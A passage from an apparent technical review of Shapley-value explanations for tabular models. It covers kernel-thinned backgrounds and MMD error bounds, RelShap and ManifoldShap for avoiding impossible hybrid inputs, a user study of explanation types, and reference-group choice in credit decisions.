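The typical error of $m$ random rows is of order $1/\sqrt{m}$ by the square-root rule, so $\sqrt{n}$ random rows from a dataset of $n$ rows have a typical error of order $n^{-1/4}$. Dwivedi and Mackey prove that the MMD of $\sqrt{n}$ thinned rows is, with high probability, of order $n^{-1/2}\sqrt{\log n}$ when the data lie in a bounded region. If we ignore the constants and the logarithm, 100 rows from 10,000 would have an error of 0.1 if chosen at random and 0.01 if thinned.

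*Generalized Kernel Thinning* (Dwivedi and Mackey, 2021) gives an error bound for any single function in the kernel's family, and the bound does not weaken as the number of features grows. For 1,024 rows thinned to 32, it guarantees an error below about 0.20 times the function's norm with a probability of at least one half. The typical error of 32 random rows is at most 0.18 times the norm, so at this size the theorem does not establish any advantage for thinning, and evidence for one has to come from experiments.

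### From a match on inputs to the error in v(S)

Baniecki and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect better explanations. They state that replacing the full background with a compressed one changes $v(S)$ by at most $C$ times the MMD, where $C$ is the model's largest absolute output. A bound on $v(S)$ also limits the error in the attributions, because each attribution is a weighted average of differences between two values of $v$. If no $v(S)$ is off by more than $\varepsilon$, no attribution is off by more than $2\varepsilon$.

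The proof is short. Let $p(z)$ and $q(z)$ be the densities of the absent features in the full and compressed backgrounds. The change in $v(S)$ is

$$\Delta v(S)=\int f(x_S,z)\,[p(z)-q(z)]\,dz,$$

and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the integral of a product, gives

$$\Delta v(S)^2\le\int f(x_S,z)^2\,dz\;\int [p(z)-q(z)]^2\,dz.$$

The proof then replaces the first integral with $C^2$ and identifies the second with an estimate of the squared MMD.

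The statement leaves out a condition needed to replace the first integral with $C^2$. The integral adds up $f^2$ over every possible value of the absent features, so it stays below $C^2$ only if that region has a volume of at most 1. Baniecki and colleagues state the result for feature values of any size, where the integral is infinite even for a model that always outputs 0.5. In five of their datasets, every feature runs from 0 to 1, and the step is nearly sound. In most of the others, they standardised the features to have a standard deviation of 1. If ten absent features each run from −3 to 3, the region's volume is $6^{10}$, about 60 million, and the bound grows by a factor of 7,776, the square root of that volume.

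Another difficulty is that the proof needs densities, and a finite set of rows has none. The proof uses a kernel density estimate, which spreads each row into a smooth hump, so it bounds the change in an average over humps, whereas $v(S)$ is an average over the rows themselves. Limiting the model's output isn't enough to bound the change in that average. For any 32 distinct rows out of 1,024, a model could output 1 for exactly those rows and 0 for everything else. Its base value would be 1 with those 32 rows as the background and 0.03 with all 1,024, however low the MMD between the two sets.

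The MMD gives a sound bound on the error in $v(S)$ only when the model is smooth. If the model, as a function of the absent features, belongs to the kernel's family, then by the definition of MMD the error is at most the norm of that function times the MMD computed on the absent features. A decision tree's output jumps at each threshold, so it doesn't belong to the Gaussian kernel's family and the bound doesn't apply.

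Even where the bound holds, it may be far above the actual error. The two sides of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality are equal only if the model's output is proportional to $p-q$, so that it peaks where the small background has too few rows. There is no reason to expect real models to follow that pattern. A model that always outputs 0.9 has no background error, yet its bound is 0.9 times the MMD. Lowering the MMD therefore lowers the bound but not necessarily the error, so one background can have a lower MMD than another and still have a larger error.

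### Results on more than 50 datasets

Baniecki and colleagues compared compressed backgrounds with random ones of the same size on more than 50 datasets, repeating each selection 33 times. Each background contained about $\sqrt{n}$ of a dataset's $n$ rows, such as 32 from 1,000. The models were neural networks and XGBoost. The researchers tested Kernel SHAP, Permutation SHAP, and three other types of explanation: SAGE, which divides a model's overall performance among its features; expected gradients, which uses a neural network's slopes between background rows and the explained case; and plots of feature effects.

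They measured error as the absolute difference from a full-background reference, averaged over all cases and features. The reference used the whole validation set, which is data held back from training, but for large datasets they capped it at 20 times the size of the compressed background. They averaged three reference runs because some explainers also draw random coalitions or feature orders.

The table shows the errors for four neural networks. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, HELOC contains applications for home-equity credit, and Gaussian is synthetic. Baniecki and colleagues rescaled the errors for display, so only errors within the same cell can be compared.

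| Dataset | Features | Kernel SHAP, random → compressed | Permutation SHAP, random → compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 7 | 10 → 6 (−40%) | 11 → 6 (−45%) |
| Gaussian | 20 | 13 → 8 (−38%) | 15 → 11 (−27%) |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 23 → 14 (−39%) | 25 → 17 (−32%) |
| HELOC | 23 | 67 → 41 (−39%) | 72 → 48 (−33%) |

The error also varied less between repeats. On HELOC, the standard deviation of Kernel SHAP's error fell from 15 to 7. Permutation SHAP improved less than Kernel SHAP on three of the four datasets, perhaps because it sampled only ten feature orders, and a better background can't remove that sampling error.

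By the square-root rule, random sampling would need about 2.7 times as many rows to cut its error by 39 per cent. Baniecki and colleagues tested this directly on 48 datasets and found that compressed backgrounds often matched the error of random ones two to three times as large. For expected gradients, compression reduced the error by 35 per cent on images of handwritten digits, 40 per cent on images of clothing and 21 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

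This saving is useful but much smaller than one might expect from the asymptotic rates. If 32 thinned rows were as good as the 1,000 they came from, random sampling would need about 30 times as many rows to match them.

The time spent on compression hardly matters. Explaining about 9,000 cases with Kernel SHAP on a personal computer took 30 minutes with 128 background rows and about 60 times as long with the full background, which served as the reference.

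A single pair of runs can exaggerate the benefit. Baniecki and colleagues plot one example for Permutation SHAP on COMPAS in which the error falls by 86 per cent, from 0.0227 to 0.0032, but the average fall over the 33 repeats was 45 per cent.

Hwang and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from compression on Give Me Some Credit. With 100 rows, compressed backgrounds were on average 0.006 to 0.009 from the reference, depending on the model, which is almost the same distance as random backgrounds. The top-ranked features still changed between runs with compressed backgrounds. Both teams used this dataset and Kernel SHAP, but they trained different models and measured distance differently, so the 39 per cent in the table may not hold for another model of the same data.

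### Clustering and other distances

Baniecki and colleagues also tested k-medoids, a form of clustering that represents each group by its most central real row. This avoids the invented customers that K-means produces, but the explanations often had higher errors than those from compressed rows.

One reason may be that cluster centres don't follow the density of the data. According to a classical result discussed in *EMS Coreset* (Yin, Liu and Wang, 2026), if K-means uses many centres on data with density $p$ in $d$ dimensions, the density of the centres is proportional to $p^{d/(d+2)}$. With one feature the exponent is 1/3, so a region with eight times as many customers gets only twice as many centres. If every centre counts equally, the background gives too much weight to unusual customers. The distortion shrinks as features are added, and weighting each centre by the size of its cluster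 corrects it.

Yin and colleagues build weighted backgrounds with EMS, which shares each data point among several nearby centres instead of assigning it to one. They aim for a low Sinkhorn distance, which is a faster variant of the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement that turns one distribution into another. WCSL, a slower alternative, fits equally weighted points using a similar distance. In their SHAP experiment, they explained boosted-tree models with backgrounds of 64 points and measured the mean absolute error relative to explanations that used the full training background, averaged over five runs. They used a census dataset and a diabetes regression dataset with 89 test cases.

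| Background | Census, attributions | Census, base value | Diabetes, attributions | Diabetes, base value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMS, shared points | 0.0051 | 0.033 | 1.04 | 1.38 |
| EMS, unshared points | 0.0081 | 0.037 | 1.43 | 2.17 |
| K-means, equal weights | 0.0058 | 0.043 | 1.39 | 10.75 |
| WCSL | 0.0055 | 0.010 | 1.44 | 5.24 |

EMS probably gives more accurate attributions than K-means because it shares the points, although Yin and colleagues partly credit the weights. Their table includes EMS with unshared points, which is essentially K-means with weighted centres. On Diabetes, its base value is far more accurate than that of equally weighted K-means, but its attributions are slightly worse, and on the census data they are clearly worse. The weights therefore seem to have corrected the base value without improving the attributions. The experiment reports no SHAP errors for random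 rows, so it doesn't show whether EMS is better than the ordinary practice of using them.

A background that kernel thinning selects for low MMD will naturally score well on MMD, so Baniecki and colleagues also checked the Wasserstein distance, total variation and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Compressed rows were closer to the dataset than random rows on all three, while k-medoids gave no consistent improvement. Total variation is the largest difference in the share of rows that the two distributions assign to any region. The Kullback–Leibler divergence uses ratios of probabilities and heavily penalises values that are common in one distribution but rare in the other.

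Total variation limits the error for every model with outputs between 0 and 1, however sharply the output changes, but it can't rank small backgrounds. Any 32 distinct rows out of 1,024 have the same total variation from the full set, 0.97. Baniecki and colleagues therefore computed total variation and the Kullback–Leibler divergence one feature at a time and averaged the three largest values. This makes the measures usable, but they no longer detect errors in how features combine. For example, a background could match the ages and the incomes separately and still pair them wrongly.

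### What a match on inputs leaves untested

Two rows that are similar according to the kernel can get very different outputs from the model. The earlier model outputs 1 for anyone who uses more than 90 per cent of their credit limit. Suppose half the customers use 89 per cent and half use 91 per cent, and the background contains only the first group. With the same kernel as before, the MMD is 0.05, far below the 0.28 of the best pair in the earlier example. But the base value is 0 instead of 0.5, an error twice as large as that pair's 0.25.

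Dwivedi and Mackey guarantee little for models outside the kernel's family. A modified version of their algorithm keeps the error for any bounded function to order $n^{-1/4}\sqrt{\log n}$, which is slightly worse than the rate for random rows. This may be why the top three features of Hwang and colleagues' decision tree differed from the reference more often with compressed rows than with random rows. However, compression did reduce errors for XGBoost, whose output also jumps, perhaps because adding up many small trees makes the output smoother.

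The kernel's width determines which differences between two datasets affect the MMD. Baniecki and colleagues set $\sigma=\sqrt{2d}$ for $d$ features. When every feature runs from 0 to 1, two rows at opposite extremes on every feature still have a similarity of $e^{-1/4}$, or 0.78. With a kernel this wide, the MMD is roughly the distance between the two average rows divided by $\sqrt{2d}$, and differences in spread or correlation add much less. However, two backgrounds with the same average row can produce quite different explanations of a nonlinear model. A narrower kernel would make the MMD more sensitive to differences in spread and correlation, but Baniecki and colleagues leave the choice of kernel to future work.

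Categorical features fit this scheme poorly because a Gaussian kernel needs distances. If occupations have code numbers, the kernel treats occupation 1 as closer to occupation 2 than to occupation 9, even though the numbers are arbitrary. For most of their datasets, Baniecki and colleagues replaced each category with the average outcome of its members, a technique called target encoding. Two occupations with the same default rate then become identical, even if people in one default mainly when their incomes are low and people in the other when their debts are high. They report that the encoding worked well, but they trained their models on the encoded features, so the models couldn't distinguish such occupations either. Their result is therefore little evidence of how well the encoding would work for a model that receives the original categories. They suggest either leaving categorical features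 out of the compression or encoding them only for that step.

Any small background with equal weights represents rare groups poorly. In a background of 32 rows, each row counts for 3.1 per cent, so a group that makes up 1 per cent of the data is either missing or overrepresented by a factor of three. Baniecki and colleagues found similar gaps when they summarised explanations of film reviews. Their random sample contained no review with the important word "superbly", and their compressed sample contained none with "disgrace".

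Compression also reproduces the dataset's flaws. Dwivedi and Mackey note that the MMD between the compressed rows and the population is at most the sum of two MMDs, one between the population and the dataset and the other between the dataset and the compressed rows. Thinning reduces only the second. If a bank's records leave out people it rejected before they completed an application, even a perfect compression leaves them out. If an applicant wants to know how she differs from people whose loans the bank approved, the bank should select those people's rows before compressing.

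## A loan model tested on applicants who could not exist

Even a background that matches its dataset perfectly can produce hybrid inputs that describe no real person, because marginal filling ignores the values of the present features. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) uses a small loan model to show how much this can change an explanation.

The database has one table of applicants and another of their transactions. A query adds up each person's transactions and produces a single table with four features: age, life stage (young, middle or older), employment and total amount. An XGBoost model uses these to predict whether the lender will approve a loan. The prediction to be explained is for a self-employed applicant who is 35, in the middle life stage, and has a total of 119. The lender turned the application down.

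One of the background rows is a 63-year-old in the older life stage. If the coalition contains only age, Kernel SHAP keeps the explained applicant's age, 35, and takes the life stage from the background row. The result is a 35-year-old in the older life stage. The database cannot contain such a person, because each age in it belongs to a single life stage.

With hybrids like this one included, life stage receives an attribution of +0.2299 and ranks first. When RelShap, the method Lee and colleagues propose, enforces the database's rules, life stage receives exactly zero and age ranks first. Both calculations used every coalition and every background row, so the difference comes from the value functions, not from estimation error that more sampling could reduce.

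### How RelShap enforces the rules

The 35-year-old breaks a functional dependency, a rule that the value of one feature fixes the value of another. Age determines life stage if any two rows with the same age also have the same life stage. Life stage does not determine age here, since ages 35 and 54 both count as middle. RelShap finds some dependencies in the database's design, where an applicant number identifies one applicant, and others in the query, which produces one total per applicant. It also searches the data for any feature, or pair of features, that always determines another.

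RelShap can also enforce other kinds of rules. A domain constraint might require the currency to be US dollars, Canadian dollars or Mexican pesos if the region is North America. A denial constraint forbids a combination of values, such as "yes" under both male and female, which marginal filling can produce when a table stores gender as separate yes-or-no columns.

By default, RelShap starts from the marginal background and allows only completions that satisfy the rules. An optional provenance mode also traces each row back to the original tables. Only one applicant in the database is 35, so in this mode fixing age at 35 determines every other feature. The table shows how each method completes the coalition that contains only age, using the same background row.

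| Method | Age | Life stage | Employment | Total amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 35 | older | unemployed | 114 |
| RelShap, dependencies only | 35 | middle | unemployed | 114 |
| RelShap with provenance | 35 | middle | self-employed | 119 |

The rules also make some coalitions equivalent. Age determines life stage, so adding life stage to a coalition that already contains age changes nothing. RelShap expands each sampled coalition to include every feature that its members determine, and it can reuse the result when another coalition expands to the same set. With four features and this one dependency, only 12 of the 16 coalitions are distinct. Reuse does not change the Shapley values. It cut Kernel SHAP's time per explanation from 20.0 to 12.1 seconds on a dataset of customer cancellations, but the extra bookkeeping doubled the time on German Credit.

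This equivalence only partly explains why life stage received a value of zero. In half of all feature orders, life stage is added before age and can still change the output. Its contributions in those orders must also have cancelled out, and Lee and colleagues note that the exact zero does not necessarily generalise.

A linear example from their appendix shows what usually happens. Suppose $x_1$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 8, and $x_2$ is half of $x_1$, rounded up. The model $x_1 + x_2$ predicts 12 for the case (8, 4). The base value is 7, which leaves 5 to divide between the two features.

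| How absent features are filled | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| $x_1$ fixes $x_2$, but $x_2$ places no limit on $x_1$ | 4.25 | 0.75 |
| Only pairs that occur in the data | 2.75 | 2.25 |

Lee and colleagues use the middle row to illustrate RelShap. Half of the derived feature's marginal attribution moves to the feature that determines it. But this version still pairs $x_2 = 4$ with $x_1 = 1$, which never happens. Their formal definition excludes such pairs and produces the last row, where $x_2$ receives three times as much. The result depends heavily on how the software treats a derived feature when its source is absent.

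### Two formulas with the same predictions

Researchers argued about impossible inputs long before RelShap, and a simple example illustrates most of the dispute. Suppose two features are always equal in the data and have a mean of 0, and the case being explained is (1, 1). One model computes $x_2$. Another computes $10x_1 - 9x_2$, which gives the same result for every real case because the features are equal.

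| Model | Marginal attributions | Conditional attributions |
|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| $10x_1 - 9x_2$ | (10, −9) | (0.5, 0.5) |

For a linear model, a feature's marginal attribution is its coefficient times the distance of its value from the mean, so the two formulas get very different explanations. Under conditional filling, knowing either feature reveals the other, so the first one added raises the value from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.5.

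Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued for marginal filling in *Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI* (2020), and Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics summarise the argument in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023). The argument is that an explanation should capture the effect of setting some of the model's inputs. Typing a new value into one field doesn't change the others, even if the real quantities are related, so the remaining inputs should keep their usual distribution. On this view, $x_1$ should get zero in the model that never uses it, and the conditional value of 0.5 is wrong.

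The attributions of 10 and −9 also show a risk that an engineer would want to know about before deployment, and the conditional attributions don't. If a data feed fails and $x_1$ arrives as 0 instead of 1, the model that computes $x_2$ still outputs 1, while the other outputs −9.

Training doesn't constrain a model's output for pairs of feature values that never occur, so that output may be arbitrary. Marginal attributions depend on such outputs, so they can differ between two models that make the same prediction for every real applicant. *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a price recorded in two currencies, where two formulas with identical predictions receive attributions of (20, 1) and (2, 19). Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021) and Frye and colleagues (2021) developed ways to fill absent features conditionally, so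 that the completed inputs resemble real data.

Someone can also exploit the impossible inputs. Slack and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that used only a sensitive feature, such as race, for real people but switched to irrelevant features for hybrid inputs. Taufiq and colleagues repeated the attack with the records of 6,172 criminal defendants. Marginal explanations ranked an irrelevant feature first more often than race. Conditional explanations also failed, because Taufiq and colleagues had made the irrelevant features correlate with race, and conditional filling shares credit among correlated features.

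Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice of attribution method should depend on the purpose of the explanation. An engineer who wants to know how a model will respond to a faulty input needs attributions that are true to the model. A medical researcher looking for risk factors needs attributions that are true to the data, because findings about a disease shouldn't depend on which of two equivalent formulas the model learned.

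A loan applicant wants to know what the lender's model used, which favours marginal filling. But she has little use for a reason that depends on how the model would score a 35-year-old in the older life stage.

### The difficulty of estimating conditional distributions

Using the conditional value function requires estimating conditional distributions, which can be difficult in practice. These distributions are obvious in the example with two equal features, but in a real table, few or no rows may share the explained person's exact age, income and debts.

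Zhao and colleagues divide the resulting error into two parts. Observation bias comes from having too few rows and shrinks as the data grow. Structural bias comes from a wrong assumption, such as treating dependent features as independent, and more data will not remove it. Methods that reduce one often increase the other. For example, grouping similar rows provides more data for each estimate, but it may combine rows that differ in ways that matter.

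Their example of observation bias uses the model $10x_2$ and two independent features, each with mean 0. A sample of 100 rows includes an outlier, (5, 1), which is also the case to explain. The simplest way to estimate the average output when $x_1 = 5$ is to average the outputs of all rows with that value. Only the outlier has it, and its output is 10. Learning $x_1$ therefore appears to raise the output from about 0 to 10, and $x_1$ receives an attribution of about 5, although the model ignores it. This is an error under both the marginal and conditional definitions, which each give $x_1$ an attribution of zero because the features are independent.

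RelShap's provenance mode has a similar weakness. If the database contains only one 35-year-old, age alone determines employment and total amount, so the coalition containing only age produces the full prediction. That is reasonable if the database lists everyone the lender will ever consider. But if another 35-year-old might apply later, age is getting credit for the coincidence that only one person in the database is 35.

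More sophisticated estimators can make the same mistake. Frye and colleagues proposed training a neural network to predict the model's output from incomplete inputs. Zhao and colleagues tested this approach on bicycle-rental and census data after adding a feature of pure noise, which was usually near 0 but was near 10 about one time in a thousand. Even when trained on the full training set, the network gave the noise feature high importance in cases where that feature was near 10. On the census data, marginal explanations had settled by about 1,000 rows. With 10,000 rows, the network's explanations were still further from their full-data values than the marginal explanations were from theirs.

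Marginal filling avoids most of this difficulty but generates unfamiliar inputs. Zhao and colleagues measured how many by training a classifier to tell real rows from artificial ones, then counting the hybrid inputs that scored below 0.3 for realism.

| How absent features are filled | Bicycle data | Census data |
|---|---|---|
| From one background row at a time (marginal) | 54% | 45% |
| Each feature from a different random row | 76% | 69% |
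| From one fixed row | 67% | 76% |
| At random across each feature's range | 87% | 90% |

These figures depend on the classifier and the cut-off, and an input can look unfamiliar without being impossible. Still, they show that copying all the absent features from a single row preserves some realism, because those features are at least consistent with one another.

In another test, the census data recorded each person's working week in both hours and minutes. Marginal explanations credited only the hours. Zhao and colleagues call this structural bias, since the two columns contain the same information, but it is an error only if the target is the conditional attribution. If the model uses only the hours, an explanation of what the model uses should give the minutes zero. The neural network credited both columns unequally, which is wrong even by the conditional standard.

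### ManifoldShap as a compromise

Taufiq and colleagues tried to keep the advantages of marginal filling without its most unrealistic inputs. Their method, ManifoldShap, fills in the absent features as usual and then discards hybrids that fall outside a chosen region $Z$, which should cover the realistic data. In the simplest setting, where setting one input leaves the others unchanged, write $h_b = (x_S, b_{\bar S})$ for the hybrid made with background row $b$. The value function is then

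$$v(S) = \frac{\sum_{b \in B} f(h_b)\,\mathbf{1}[h_b \in Z]}{\sum_{b \in B} \mathbf{1}[h_b \in Z]},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[h_b \in Z]$ is 1 if the hybrid lies in the region and 0 otherwise. The region might contain every point where the data are dense enough, or a trained classifier might decide which points belong.

Changing the model outside $Z$ cannot change these attributions, so attacks like those Slack and colleagues devised fail if $Z$ is chosen well. In the test on criminal defendants, race ranked first for most people, and the irrelevant features never ranked first. Taufiq and colleagues also prove that, among methods that have this protection and average the model's output over some distribution, theirs stays as close as possible to the original interventional distribution.

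The protection has a drawback, which was measured using two features with a correlation of 0.85. The model's output was $x_1$ within a region meant to hold 99.9 per cent of the data, and $x_1$ plus a multiple of $x_2$ outside it. The table shows how often each method ranked $x_2$ first across 500 cases.

| Method | Nothing added outside the region | Five times $x_2$ added |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0% | more than 50% |
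| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |
| Conditional | more than 30% | more than 10% |

When the model ignored $x_2$ everywhere, marginal filling was always right, but ManifoldShap was occasionally wrong. Discarding hybrids makes the remaining values of one feature depend on the other, so some credit goes to the feature the model ignores.

The size of the region controls this trade-off. In the example with two equal features, a very large region keeps nearly every hybrid and gives the marginal answers, (0, 1) and (10, −9). A narrow band around the line where the features are equal keeps only hybrids near (1, 1) once either feature is present, so both models get roughly (0.5, 0.5). ManifoldShap therefore becomes the conditional method when realistic inputs form a thin region, which is when the dispute matters most. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy suffers if the data are sparse or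 confined to fewer dimensions than the full input space.

In this example, enforcing the rules makes RelShap true to the data rather than to the model, although Lee and colleagues describe it as independent of that choice because it can restrict any background method. If each feature determines the other under the rules, RelShap expands either single-feature coalition to include both and returns (0.5, 0.5) for both models.

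### What RelShap's controlled test assumes

The same issue affects the main evidence for RelShap. Lee and colleagues built a function with two features, age and life stage. It outputs 1 for anyone over 50 and 0 for everyone else. If the life stage doesn't match the age, it also adds a penalty of $\delta$ times 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, depending on the life stage. Real applicants never trigger the penalty, so Lee and colleagues took age ranking above life stage as the ground truth. They then raised $\delta$ from 0 to 10 to see which methods would still rank age first.

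One comparison shows why marginal filling struggles. Take a 35-year-old in the middle stage and a background row aged 63 in the older stage, and suppose the constants are 0.6 for middle and 0.9 for older. The four outputs are:

- neither feature present, (63, older): 1
- age present, (35, older): $0.9\delta$
- life stage present, (63, middle): $1 + 0.6\delta$
- both present, (35, middle): 0

Averaging the two orders gives age an attribution of $0.15\delta - 1$ and life stage an attribution of $-0.15\delta$. With no penalty ($\delta = 0$), these are −1 and 0. With $\delta = 10$, they are 0.5 and −1.5, so life stage has the larger attribution in magnitude, even though the predictions for real people are the same.

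In the experiment, 31.8 per cent of Kernel SHAP's coalitions broke the dependency, compared with 4.8 per cent for an estimated conditional method and 5.1 per cent for ManifoldShap. Kernel SHAP ranked life stage first more often as the penalty grew. The other two methods were less sensitive to the penalty but still ranked life stage first for a substantial share of applicants. RelShap's coalitions never broke the dependency, and it always ranked age first.

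This ground truth already favours fidelity to the data, because Lee and colleagues judge the function by its behaviour on valid inputs. The function does use life stage, but only for the kind of input that marginal filling creates. Kernel SHAP's answer is therefore correct for its own target and counts as a mistake only by their standard. When $\delta = 0$, the function ignores life stage everywhere, and exact marginal attributions give life stage zero for every applicant.

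The test also does not follow the conditional standard consistently. For a 22-year-old, knowing the life stage determines the prediction just as well as knowing the age, because everyone in the young life stage is under 50. Exact conditional attributions would therefore give the two features equal shares, and a small estimation error would determine which ranked first. This may be one reason the estimated conditional method did poorly. Age adds information only in the middle stage, which includes people on both sides of 50.

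RelShap consistently favors age, even though its formal definition gives the same tie for the 22-year-old. That preference probably depends on how the software breaks ties or handles life stage when age is absent.

Lee and colleagues ran similar tests with four features, and with XGBoost models trained on German Credit and on UW-CSE, a database about a university department. They increased an arbitrary penalty on invalid inputs and checked whether the explanations changed. RelShap's explanations stayed the same whenever it enforced all the rules whose violation triggered the penalty. This is a sensible check of the software and evidence that RelShap protects against manipulation, but it can't show that the explanations are better, because any method that never runs the model on invalid inputs would pass.

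### Results on nine datasets

The penalty in the controlled function could grow to many times the function's normal output. To see how much the rules matter for ordinary models, Lee and colleagues used nine datasets. They reorganised five standard tables, including German Credit and a speed-dating survey, into relational form. The other four datasets were relational databases, one of them synthetic. They trained four types of model and sampled coalitions in three ways: Kernel SHAP, a simple Monte Carlo method, and Leverage SHAP, which spreads its samples more evenly over coalition sizes.

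On the datasets without domain or denial constraints, 64 to 74 per cent of coalitions broke at least one functional dependency, depending on the sampling method. Adding provenance rules raised the share that broke at least one rule to between 82 and 93 per cent. These percentages include coalitions that broke only one rule, and some datasets have many rules. TPC-H, a benchmark database of business transactions, has 426 dependencies. At least 95 per cent of its coalitions broke one or more, but the average coalition broke only 16 to 20 per cent of them.

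Some of these rules may also be accidents of the data. If every customer in a table has a different bank balance, the balance determines every other feature, and any new combination counts as a violation. Pairs of features are even more likely to have unique values. All six dependencies in German Credit, which has 1,000 rows, require a pair, as do 42 of the 45 in one of the bank datasets. A combination that breaks such a rule may be possible but absent from the data. Lee and colleagues let users inspect the rules and warn that false rules, which small datasets can produce, would carry over into the explanations.

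Enforcing the rules often changed which features ranked highest. Replacing one of the top three features gives a Jaccard distance of 0.5. With dependencies alone, the average top-3 distance from the default explanation was 0.45. On datasets that also had domain and denial constraints, the average with those added was 0.57. Across all settings, the average ranged from 0.11 on a dataset of employee access requests to 0.80 on the speed-dating survey.

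Lee and colleagues compared these distances with the Mallows reference model that Hwang and colleagues used. They took the midpoint of the model's range, about 0.40, as the level expected by chance. The average distance with dependencies alone is only slightly above that level. A more direct comparison would have been with the distance between two default explanations that used different sampled coalitions.

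For the XGBoost model on TPC-H, provenance rules replaced nearly all of the top three features under Kernel SHAP and Monte Carlo, with distances of 0.92 and 0.95 in strict mode, but the distance under Leverage SHAP was 0.00. All three methods estimate the same Shapley values, so they should agree once they have enough samples. At least one must have been far from those values, and part of the apparent effect of the rules could be sampling error.

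UW-CSE has only seven features, few enough to avoid this problem. Lee and colleagues calculated its explanations exactly, and enforcing the rules still changed the rankings. As in the loan example, the change came from the value function. Whether the change was an improvement depends on which value function fits the user's question.

### Whether the choice of filling helps people

Another way to choose between explanations is to test which ones help people make decisions. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight kinds of Shapley explanation in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, five of whom were professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets: maternal health, German Credit, home-equity loans, income and card fraud.

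For each case, participants saw a risk score from a logistic regression or a boosted-tree model. Most scores came with a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short written reasons derived from them. A control condition had no explanation. Participants decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

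The table gives odds ratios, adjusted for factors such as the difficulty of the case and the participant's experience. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means no difference from the control condition. For clarity, 1 is the average over all explanations.

| How absent features are filled | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
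| At random across each feature's range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each feature drawn independently | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| From altered cases with a different outcome | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| From rows with chosen model outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No kind of explanation reliably improved accuracy. Several raised confidence, and the conditional explanation raised it most. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily. The results are consistent with that worry, but people could also become more confident without following more of the model's mistakes.

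The study could have missed a moderate effect on accuracy. For the conditional explanations, the standard error implies a 95 per cent interval from about 0.7 to 1.4, which is consistent with either a worthwhile benefit or a real harm. Most participants also had no particular knowledge of the subject they were judging.

Standard quality scores did not predict which explanations people would find useful. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues calculated five scores for each explanation. Two measured faithfulness by removing or restoring features in order of importance and tracking the model's uncertainty. The other three measured stability under small changes to the input, contrast between cases with different outcomes, and sparsity, which is how concentrated the attributions are on a few features.

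None of the five scores was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. Filling missing features with zeros scored best on the removal test but had the lowest clarity. Explanations based on rows with chosen model outputs were the sparsest and did best when features were restored, yet participants often found them confusing. Since no explanation improved participants' accuracy, the study provided little evidence on whether the scores predict better decisions.

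Approximation error complicates the comparison between marginal and conditional filling. To produce explanations quickly, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate each kind of attribution. The networks' top feature matched that of a more careful Kernel SHAP calculation in 80 per cent of cases for marginal explanations but only 63 per cent for conditional ones. The conditional explanations that participants saw were therefore partly approximation error.

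Participants gave the highest clarity ratings to explanations made by drawing each absent feature independently, which breaks every link between the filled-in features. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, this method produced more unfamiliar inputs than ordinary marginal filling. People can therefore find an explanation clear even when it relies heavily on unrealistic cases, so clarity ratings are a poor way to detect such cases. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues left out ManifoldShap because it was too slow for live fraud detection, and Lee and colleagues have not yet tested RelShap with users.

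## Choosing a reference group to fit the question

Rules like RelShap's restrict which hybrid inputs the model receives, but someone still has to decide whose values fill the absent features. That decision determines whether the explanation addresses why a prediction differs from the average prediction, from one at the approval threshold, or from those of a comparable group.

Merrick and Taly, who want users to choose the comparison deliberately, recommend settling it before computing anything.

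Their loan example uses a five-feature model that predicts default on loans from Lending Club, an online lender. The model gives one high-income borrower a default risk of 0.28, which is too high for approval if the lender accepts only the safest 15 per cent of applications. The table shows the borrower's attributions against two reference groups.

| | All applicants | Accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
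| Base value | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Recently opened accounts rank first in both comparisons. The last three features have zero attribution in the first comparison but make up about a third of the total in the second. A borrower who saw only the first column would conclude that her debts had no effect.

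The debt ratio's attribution is zero partly because positive and negative attributions from different background rows cancel out. Merrick and Taly clustered the background rows by the attributions they produced. The debt ratio received 0.04 against one cluster, which contained 24 per cent of the rows, and −0.06 against another, which contained 14 per cent.

Changing the reference group can also change the main reason given for a score. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) simulates an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53 per cent of her revolving credit. Delinquency contributed most to her worse score when she was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. When the comparison was instead with passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more like hers, and who used 27 per cent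 of their credit on average, her revolving credit use contributed most.

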